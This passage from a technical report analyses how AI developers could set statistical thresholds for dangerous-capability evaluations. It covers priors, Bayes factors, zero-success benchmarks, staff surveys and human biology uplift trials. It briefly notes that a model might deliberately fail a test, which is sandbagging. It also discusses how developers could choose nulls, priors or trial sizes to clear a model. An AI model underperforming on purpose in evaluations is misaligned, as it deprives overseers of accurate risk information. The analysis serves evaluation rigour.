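A developer can avoid stating a prior by using a fixed p-value bar, but the bar still reflects a view about priors and how bad each kind of error would be. Physicists accept five sigma partly because of what Lyons calls the "subconscious Bayes' factor", meaning that they have prior odds in mind even when they report only p-values. If an experiment seemed to show that proton collisions don't conserve energy, they would want extremely strong evidence, because they are so confident that energy is conserved. This is partly why Lyons suggested a different sigma level for each search.

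Dorigo lists 14 claims from particle physics that show how much plausibility matters. All six claims at three or five sigma were true, and all eight at four or six sigma were false. The true claims were about effects that established theory predicted, such as the top quark and the Higgs boson. The false ones included claims of faster-than-light neutrinos and of a particle made of five quarks. Dorigo chose the list to make a point, so the proportions mean little. But in these cases, knowing whether theory predicted the effect would have been a better guide than the sigma level.

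The decision rule shows which prior odds and loss ratios would justify a significance bar. With 46 attempts and flat curves on each side of 20%, each bar gives the same decisions as the rule for some range of these values. The table gives the loss ratio that would justify each bar if the prior odds were even, and the prior odds that would justify it if the loss ratio were 100.

| Rule | Successes needed to restrict | Loss ratio, if prior odds are even | Prior odds, if the loss ratio is 100 |
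|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed unless ruled out at 5% | 5 | 53 to 135 | About even |
| Crossed if the observed rate is at least 20% | 10 | 2.0 to 3.6 | Between 1 to 50 and 1 to 28 |
| Not crossed unless shown at 5% | 15 | 0.07 to 0.15 | Between 1 to 1,400 and 1 to 660 |
| Not crossed unless shown at three sigma | 19 | 0.0014 to 0.0043 | Between 1 to 70,000 and 1 to 23,000 |
| Not crossed unless shown at five sigma | 25 | Less than 0.000002 | Between 1 to 260 million and 1 to 54 million |

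A developer who started at even odds and waited for three sigma before restricting a model would be acting as if a false alarm were at least 230 times as bad as a missed danger. Few people would defend that for biological weapons. The rule in the top row is much easier to defend, because it suits someone who starts at even odds and considers a missed danger about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer could adopt that rule without mentioning priors, and a Bayesian with those views would make the same decisions.

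An analyst can also derive a significance bar from an explicit prior. In a method Held and colleagues describe, the analyst finds how sceptical a prior centred on "no effect" would have to be to make a significant result unconvincing. *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) accepts a result as credible in its own right only if the data conflict with that sceptical prior. This leads to a bar of 0.0056 instead of 0.05. Opus 4's p-value of 0.030 would not meet it. However, a stricter bar is less cautious when the test is used to rule a capability in.

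### Could a developer choose a convenient prior?

Developers have a commercial interest in finding that their models have not crossed a threshold. With a loss ratio of 100, a developer could avoid restricting Sonnet 4 by claiming a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that the model had crossed. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in drug approval. A company usually knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works, but the regulator can't simply ask for the company's prior, because the company may gain by misreporting it. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) starts from the same difficulty.

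A developer has similar freedom with a p-value, though. Sonnet 4's 8 successes reject neither null hypothesis, so the developer could get the verdict it wanted by choosing the null. It could also choose the threshold rate. Opus 4's p-value against "not crossed" is 3.0% if the threshold rate is 20%, but 40% if it is 30%. The developer could also choose a harder task or run fewer attempts. With "not crossed" as the null and a 5% bar, a model with a true success rate of 30% gets flagged 40% of the time after 46 attempts, but only 15% of the time after 10.

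*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how a company responds to a p-value bar when it can choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it. In the model, a company whose product is worse than the existing alternatives should run the smallest trial allowed, if it runs one at all, because it needs luck to pass and a larger trial would cost more and make a lucky pass less likely.

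The p-value has a practical advantage because the 5% level is so familiar that outsiders would notice if a developer used 0.1% without explanation. No standard prior exists for a model having crossed a threshold. But critics can challenge a stated prior and use the reverse calculation to check whether a different one would change the decision. They may not notice the choice of an easy null or a hard task, and a developer that uses Bayes factors can also choose a task that suits its interests.

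Bates and colleagues show that a regulator can sometimes learn about a company's prior from its behaviour. Suppose a trial costs C, approval is worth R, and a useless drug passes with a probability of at most τ. A company that expects at least to break even must think its chance of approval is C/R or more. By the company's own beliefs, the chance that its drug is useless and passes anyway is at most τ. Dividing the two gives

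probability that an approved drug is useless ≤ τ × R / C.

If τ is a quarter of C/R, for example, at most 25% of approved drugs should be useless. But if τ is larger than C/R, companies can profit by testing drugs they know to be useless. In the paper's simulated example, approval is worth 100 times the cost of a trial, and companies with useless drugs start running trials once τ reaches 1%.

This argument works because a drug company can't sell a drug without running a trial. It would apply to AI only if a developer had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold until an evaluation cleared it. If the developer may release the model unless an evaluation shows a crossing, it loses nothing by skipping the test, and we can infer little about its beliefs from its decision to test.

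Even with the burden on the developer, a 5% bar could be too lenient. Suppose an evaluation that could clear a model costs $1 million, and an unrestricted release is worth an extra $100 million. A developer who privately believed its model was just above the threshold would have close to a 5% chance of gaining $100 million, so the test would be well worth its cost. Bates and colleagues note that their model leaves out lawsuits and reputational damage, which also discourage developers from testing models they believe are dangerous.

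### Fix the prior before testing

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for companies that want to use Bayesian methods as the main analysis of a trial. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* asks companies to specify and justify the full prior in the trial's protocol, and to allow time to agree on it with the FDA. They should also list in advance their criteria for including earlier studies, so that they can't pick only the favourable ones. The guidance allows success criteria that minimise expected loss, as the decision rule in this section does.

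The FDA has already accepted such an analysis. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, used a Bayesian model that incorporated results from an earlier trial. The FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

AI developers could build priors from earlier models' results in the same way, but these results become outdated quickly. A prior based on a weaker predecessor would make a crossing look less likely than it is. The FDA considers the age of data when judging its relevance, and describes ways to discount older evidence. If Sonnet 4's results were given a quarter of their full weight, for example, its 8 successes in 29 attempts would count as 2 successes in about 7. Discounting makes the prior vaguer, but it doesn't correct for newer models tending to be better.

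Developers should also be careful about borrowing the FDA's idea of a sceptical prior, which assumes that large benefits are unlikely. Such a prior makes it harder to sell an ineffective drug, but scepticism about whether a model has crossed a threshold makes it easier to release a dangerous one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns more generally that no prior is the most cautious for every purpose, and that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism.

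Kaur recommends preregistering the harm categories, the rates a test should detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria, which means recording them before collecting data. Publishing a detailed plan for a weapons evaluation could spread dangerous knowledge, so Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that national AI safety institutes keep such plans in restricted repositories and have independent reviewers check the methods before testing begins. Preregistration stops a developer from changing the prior after seeing the count, but the developer can still choose a convenient prior beforehand.

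Outsiders could set some of the numbers instead. The case is clearest for the loss ratio, because the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger, while the developer would bear much of the loss from a false alarm. It is harder to decide who should set the prior odds, since the developer knows the most about the model but also has the most to gain from a low figure. An outside body could set default odds and require the developer to present evidence for any change.

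Before the first attempt, the developer and the outside body could then convert the agreed numbers into a maximum number of successes. With prior odds of 1 to 20, a loss ratio of 100 and flat curves, a model is cleared only if the Bayes factor is below 0.2. For 29 attempts at the deduplication task, that means 5 successes or fewer, the same limit that Anthropic's 20% threshold rate gave.

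## Weigh a result with no successes

A model that fails every attempt may still have a success rate above zero, and the fewer attempts it had, the higher that rate could plausibly be. The same problem arises when no expert in a survey thinks a model is capable, or when a model gives no harmful answers to hundreds of harmful requests. Developers often cite such results when they clear a model.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

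The exact 95% upper bound on a success rate q, after n failures in a row, comes from setting the p-value (1 − q)^n equal to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For low rates, (1 − q)^n is close to e^(−nq), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported long series of operations without a death or complication. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients, and it is a poor approximation in much smaller samples.

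| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 46 | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gets the bound for n + 1 failures instead of n, which is almost the same in a large sample. Other vague priors give very different answers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The flat prior gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives 1.1%. Priors that put still more weight at the two ends can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, because a result with no reactions rules out rates near 100% and leaves only the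 weight near 0%.

All of these priors also put half their weight on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. If doctors expected the same rate for the new one, and were 95% sure its rate was below 0.75%, the upper bound after 167 patients without a serious reaction would be 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that reflects what people know. A developer could base one on earlier models, but a new model is usually built to outperform them.

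Winkler and colleagues also show that using a cautious upper bound as a test's false-positive rate can make a real illness look less likely, because the bound overstates the rate. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If her doctors had used the rule of three as the false-positive rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. A prior based on expert advice gave 5.3%. Similarly, assuming a high rate of lucky successes among harmless models makes it harder to clear a model that fails every attempt, but it also makes a success look less alarming.

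### Four researchers who all said no

The four Anthropic researchers each spent over two hours trying Claude Opus 4 on their own work, and all said it could not completely automate a junior researcher's job. Anthropic had set the threshold at "under half of participants" saying it could, so the result met that part of the rule without any statistics. Sampling error, and therefore the earlier p-value of 6.25%, matters only if the four are treated as a sample of Anthropic's researchers in general. In that case, the upper bound on the share who would have said yes is 53%, just too high to exclude half.

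The Bayes factor favours "under half" whichever hypotheses the evaluator compares, but its size varies about tenfold.

| "Under half" means | The rival hypothesis | Bayes factor for "under half" |
|---|---|---|
| Any share below 50% | Any share above 50% | 31 |
| Exactly 10% | Exactly 50% | 10.5 |
| Any share below 50% | Exactly 50% | 6.2 |

Spreading the first hypothesis over every share from 0% to 100%, instead of stopping at half, lowers the last figure to 3.2.

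With even prior odds, the factor of 31 gives a 97% probability that fewer than half of the researchers would have said yes. The factor is this large because "any share above 50%" includes shares such as 80% and 90%, which would almost never produce four noes in a row. An evaluator who expects opinion to be closely divided should use one of the smaller figures.

All of these calculations concern what researchers believe, which is only indirect evidence of what the model can do. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Anthropic's researchers would all underrate a capable model and answer no. A unanimous no would then favour "not capable" by at most 5 to 1, even if Anthropic surveyed every researcher.

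### Sixteen answers, five of them revised

By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that improvements to the model's tools and setup could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

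Their first answers varied more. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed to contradict these. It reported that each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

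In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. After the follow-up, the accurate count was 15 noes and one unknown.

The table shows tests of each version of the count against 50%. Anthropic had set no numerical threshold for this survey, so the 50% comes from the 2025 survey. The Bayes factors use a flat prior on each side of 50%.

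| How to count the answers | Yes | p-value against half | 95% upper bound | Bayes factor for "under half" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 of 16 | 10.5% | 55% | 13 |
| After follow-up, missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 0.03% | 26% | 7,300 |
| After follow-up, missing answer left out | 0 of 15 | 0.003% | 18% | 66,000 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 of 16 | 0.002% | 17% | 131,000 |

The missing answer hardly affects the verdict. The follow-up is a much bigger problem because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers suggested higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR was also concerned that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, although it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw.

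METR had a more serious objection to the answer options. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so a respondent who thought there was a 40% chance counted as a no. Sixteen answers of "<50%" could mean almost no risk or nearly even odds, and surveying more people wouldn't show which. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff can judge how much better a model would perform with improved tools, particularly if they have spent little time using the model.

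METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based that judgment on outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research during months of public use.

Anthropic skipped the follow-up conversation in its survey on Claude Mythos Preview that April. One of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and 4 gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered these numbers. If all five count as yes answers, the p-value against the hypothesis that half of staff would say yes is 4.8%, so a 5% test would reject it. The same test would not reject it using the first answers about Opus 4.6, where 5 of 16 said yes. Staff opinion was much the same in both surveys, but the two extra noes moved the p-value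 below 5% and raised the Bayes factor from 13 to 30.

### What a clean benchmark can establish

A developer can collect larger samples by testing a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds, given a testing budget. For a benchmark meant to clear a model, the ceiling is the likelihood ratio for a result with no harmful outputs.

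Kaur compares a riskier model with a safer one that has half its harm rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Suppose the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and the benchmark has 520 prompts, as AdvBench does. The likelihood ratio for a clean sheet is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77,

which favours the safer model by only 1.3 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would still see a 44% probability that the model is the riskier one.

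The evidence is weak because neither model was likely to produce many harmful outputs in 520 prompts. The riskier one would average 0.52 and the safer one 0.26. For rare harms, the likelihood ratio of the riskier model to the safer one is about e^(−d), where d is the difference between these averages, here 0.26. Favouring the safer model by 20 to 1 takes a difference of about 3, as in the rule of three. If the harm is ten times rarer, the same difference takes ten times as many prompts. Here is how many prompts with no harmful output are needed to favour the safer model by a given factor.

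| Harm rate of the riskier model | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Someone who starts at even odds and considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a false alarm needs the number of prompts in the last column. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for any entry in the top row but only the first entry in the second. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a result with no successes can't halve the odds once the riskier model's harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other evidence for any kind of weapons help that might be that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular kind is, since nobody has measured the rates well.

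A developer can also broaden what counts as harm. If the scoring rule flags partial or borderline help as well as complete instructions, the measured rate rises and the developer needs fewer prompts. The result then applies to the broader category.

### When one harmful output outweighs a clean sheet

Kaur also calculates how much a single harmful output in the same 520 prompts would show.

| Harm rate of the riskier model | Clean sheet favours | One harmful output favours |
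|---|---|---|
| 1% | Safer model, 13.7 to 1 | Safer model, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | Safer model, 3.7 to 1 | Safer model, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | Safer model, 1.3 to 1 | Riskier model, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | Safer model, 1.03 to 1 | Riskier model, 1.9 to 1 |

Finding one harmful output and finding none are equally strong evidence when the riskier model's harm rate is about 0.133%. Below that rate, finding one is stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio approaches 2 to 1 as harm gets rarer, because the riskier model is twice as likely to produce any given harmful output. The rate at which the two results are equally strong falls as the benchmark grows, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

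Kaur correctly concludes that, above the crossing point, finding no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than finding one. Between 0.133% and about 0.27%, finding none favours the safer model and finding one favours the riskier model, with the former being the stronger evidence. Above about 0.27%, even one harmful output favours the safer model, because the riskier one would usually have produced more.

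These ratios are about how often a model causes harm. Whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all is a separate question, and one success can nearly settle it. If a red team reproduces the output using a procedure with a 5% chance of a false positive, the result favours "capable" by 20 to 1. Finding no successes is only weak evidence against capability if even a capable model would rarely produce that output.

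### Positive controls

A result with no successes is informative only if a capable model would probably have succeeded under the same conditions. A positive control checks this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them.

Suppose a new model fails all 10 attempts at a task, and harmless models never succeed at it. The table shows how strongly those failures favour "not capable", depending on how many of its own 10 attempts a control model passes. It assumes that a capable new model would have the same true success rate as the control, and that every rate was equally likely before the control was tested.

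| Control model's successes | Likelihood ratio for "not capable" |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5,300 to 1 |
| 2 of 10 | 8 to 1 |
| 0 of 10 | 1.9 to 1 |

The control needs a reasonable sample too. If the evaluator treated the 8 successes as proof that capable models succeed exactly 80% of the time, the top figure would be 10 million to 1 instead of 5,300 to 1.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure succeeds on acceptable models, because a high success rate on dangerous models doesn't by itself make a failure strong evidence. Kaur gives a made-up example of a red-teaming campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One campaign that finds no harmful output favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark where dangerous models produce harmful output 0.1% of the time and acceptable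 ones 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five clean campaigns would favour "acceptable" by less than 8 to 1.

A control can't show whether the new model would deliberately fail a test that the control model took honestly. And when a threshold describes something no model has yet done, a control may not exist. Anthropic had no model that everyone agreed could replace a junior researcher, so it couldn't check whether its staff would recognise one. It could have run a partial check by giving staff work from real junior researchers, without saying who did it, and asking whether the work met the standard.

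### Dependent prompts and uncertain rates

Kaur's sample sizes assume that prompts are independent, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts came from 52 templates, 10 from each, with a correlation of 0.1 within a template. Under a beta-binomial model, a result with no harmful responses would favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by 6.2 to 1, compared with 13.7 to 1 if the prompts were independent. In a campaign where an expert adapts each request to the last answer, a hundred requests count as one attempt. A second attempt means starting again with a different person or random seed.

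Published counts don't always make the unit clear. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to Claude 2 drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is what matters to users.

Benchmark prompts may also differ from the ones a model receives after release. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without some assumption about how benchmark prompts relate to those in real use, a benchmark result with no successes puts no upper limit on the harm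 rate after release.

Assuming two fixed rates has an even larger effect. The table shows how the Bayes factor for "acceptable" after the same 520 clean prompts depends on the rates each hypothesis allows.

| "Acceptable" means | "Risky" means | Bayes factor for "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.05% | Exactly 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.001% to 0.1%, spread evenly over orders of magnitude | 0.1% to 10%, spread the same way | 7.7 |
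| Any rate below 0.1%, flat prior | Any rate above 0.1%, flat prior | 680 |

Kaur's limit applies to telling two low rates apart. Zero successes in 520 prompts is still strong evidence against a harm rate of 5%, and the flat prior in the bottom row puts over 95% of the "risky" hypothesis's probability on rates of 5% or more. An evaluator who reported the factor of 680 would therefore mostly be ruling out harm rates that nobody expected.

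## Read a human uplift trial both ways

Anthropic fixed the 20% threshold rate for the deduplication task in advance, but a human uplift trial has to estimate its comparison rate from a control group, the people who work without the AI model. If few people succeed in either group, that estimate is poor, which makes both p-values and Bayes factors less reliable.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how AI affects laboratory skills, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no instruction beyond safety and AI training.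 Active Site randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the success criteria.

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

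A one-sided Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.759. Given nine successes in total, chance alone would put four or more of them in the AI group 76% of the time if AI made no difference, so the result is no evidence that AI helped. The researchers had planned an approximate test, which would have given a p-value of about 0.64, but replaced it because so few people had succeeded. They made the change before they knew who was in which group.

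### What the trial could have detected

The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual completion rates were much lower, which left the trial with far less power. Given the control group's actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

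A non-significant result establishes little here. The test would come out non-significant about 95% of the time if AI had no effect and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, so this result favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by only 1.5 to 1. It favours "no effect" over "tripled odds" by 3.5 to 1.

The counts are more informative than the verdict. The table compares "no difference" with three sizes of benefit. The second column uses the same reasoning as Fisher's test, but in the other direction.

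| AI multiplies the odds of success by | Chance that 4 or fewer of the 9 successes are in the AI group | Likelihood ratio for "no difference", base rate fixed at 9 in 153 | Likelihood ratio for "no difference", base rate unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 15% | 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 65 | 6 |

The third column assumes that 5.9% of novices (9 in 153) would succeed without AI. Tripling the odds would raise that to 15.8%, or about 12 of the 77 people with AI, so a count of 4 would be very surprising. But the only evidence for the 5.9% is the trial itself. If AI really tripled the odds, the rates that best fit the data are about 3% without AI and 9% with it. At those rates the trial would average about two successes without AI and seven with it, which is not so far from the observed five and four. The last column allows for this by using only how the nine successes divide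 between the groups, and the evidence against a tripling falls from 65:1 to 6:1.

The 65 would be justified if someone had measured the unaided rate precisely in a much larger group. This trial is a first step toward that measurement. A post by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026) lists a baseline for novice ability among the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed widely about it.

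Even the 6 to 1 ratio is fragile. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the primary result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the likelihood ratio against tripled odds would have fallen to 2.7. The p-value would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.51, which is still not significant.

### Flat priors and forecasters' priors

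A common default for comparing two groups is to let each success rate be anything from 0% to 100%, independently of the other. Comparing this model with one where both groups share a single rate, with a flat prior, gives a Bayes factor of about 10 in favour of "no difference". Most of this apparent evidence that AI didn't help comes from the prior.

Two rates drawn this way differ by 33 percentage points on average, and both fall below 15% only about 2% of the time. Treating the rates as independent is just as unrealistic, because even after learning that 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI, someone with this prior would consider a 90% success rate with AI as likely as a 5% one. Allowing such rates counts against the alternative, as it did for Sonnet 4. Limiting every rate to between 0% and 20% lowers the Bayes factor from 10 to 2.

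Forecasts made before the results came in are a better source of priors. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows each group's median forecasts as an effect on the odds, and the result of testing that effect with the base rate left unknown.

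| Forecasters | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI | Implied effect on the odds | Likelihood ratio for "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12% | 27% | 2.7 times | 4.7 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 times | 2.9 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.6 |

The virologists' forecasts of how many novices would succeed were the furthest off, but the trial provides the least evidence against the uplift they implied, because that uplift was the smallest. The trial provides much stronger evidence about the success rates themselves. With AI, 4 of 77 novices succeeded, so the exact 95% upper bound on the success rate is 11.5%, far below the 27% that the median forecaster expected. A developer could have used this trial to rule out having crossed a threshold of "a fifth of novices can do this with our model", but not one of "our model doubles the number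 who can".

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which lowered the odds by a factor of about 1.5. This update was modest even though the result surprised most of them, and it is consistent with the small likelihood ratios above.

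### Did pooling or Bayes change the answer?

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis of all five tasks after seeing the data. People with AI did better on four of them.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
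| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

They fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model that gives each task its own AI effect but assumes that the effects come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on data from the other tasks. The model also includes a skill level for each participant. For a typical new task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the core sequence, it estimates a ratio of 1.32 and a 77.8% probability of some benefit, even though people with AI had completed the sequence slightly less often.

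The two analyses used different data, so we can't conclude from their results alone that the p-value analysis failed to detect a benefit that the Bayesian analysis found. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of pooling, we can fill in the two missing combinations of method and data.

| Data | Without a prior | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence only | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), p = 0.76 | 36% probability of a benefit, flat priors |
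| All five tasks | Ratio 1.22 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.64), p = 0.10 | Ratio 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), 85.5% probability of a benefit |

The bottom-left figures come from a simple average of the five tasks' ratios on a logarithmic scale. The interval is too narrow because this method treats the tasks as independent, even though the same people attempted all of them. Still, pooling moves the estimate from below 1 to above 1 under both the Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. Switching between those methods on the same data doesn't change which side of 1 the estimate falls on. The Bayesian model's advantage is that it handles repeated measurements on one person and variation between tasks in a single calculation, but a non-Bayesian hierarchical model could also do this.

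Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have done both. Instead, four did in one group and five in the other, presumably because the more skilled participants tended to succeed at both.

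Hong and colleagues describe their priors only as "weakly informative" and chosen to keep the parameters within a reasonable range, but they have published the code. Their sensitivity checks compared four models, which included individual skill, borrowing between tasks, both, or neither. The models gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different estimates for single tasks. Adding individual skill improved the score for predicting held-out results from about −363 to −309. Borrowing between tasks improved it by only about 2 points, so the data provide little evidence on whether borrowing is justified.

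These checks varied the model's structure but not its priors. Five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the prior on that variation could matter a good deal. Refitting the model with a wider and a narrower prior would show how much.

The 77.8% is the probability that AI helps rather than hurts, odds of about 3.5 to 1, and it leaves out the possibility that AI makes no difference. The size of the benefit matters more for a safety decision. If the statistical model's uncertainty about the core sequence is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% probability that AI at least doubled the completion rate. Under the decision rule described earlier, a developer that treats a doubling as crossing the threshold should keep the stronger safeguards if it considers a missed danger more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.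 For most people worried about biological weapons, the trial would therefore not be enough to clear the models, even though it found "no significant difference".

Hong and colleagues also tracked how far each person got. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and in a further Bayesian model the probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Treating the steps as 22 independent coin tosses would give a p-value of about 5 in a million. That would be badly wrong because the steps aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

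### How far a null result carries

The Active Site result applies to the models of mid-2025, used by novices, on one route to one kind of virus. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials for the DNA task. Many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the pieces is a computing problem, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' mistakes. Some of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was therefore bad advice, and a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

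Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although people who used the models more were not noticeably more successful. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on computer-based biology tasks, where models working alone often beat novices using them. Even so, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies are compatible because answering questions about biology is a different skill from keeping cells alive for weeks, and a threshold has to specify which skill it concerns.

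Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

### Amazon's threshold criteria

Amazon instead wrote down in advance how large an effect would count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 527 participants without specialist training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts who didn't know whether a participant had used the model scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other measures.

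In each of the four domains, one group planned for a day without the model and revised their plans with it on a second day. Another group planned only without the model, and a third only with it. Each group had 35 to 49 people. This design tests both whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch and whether it helps them improve a plan they already have.

For the model to count as providing material uplift in a domain, at least one measure had to meet all of these conditions:

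- the scores with the model were significantly higher at the 5% level, after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests
- the rise was at least 10% of the measure's scale
- both of these held for new plans and for revised plans.

The model exceeded the criteria only in the radiological domain. Amazon then trained it not to give the kinds of help it had given, updated the content filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the criteria.

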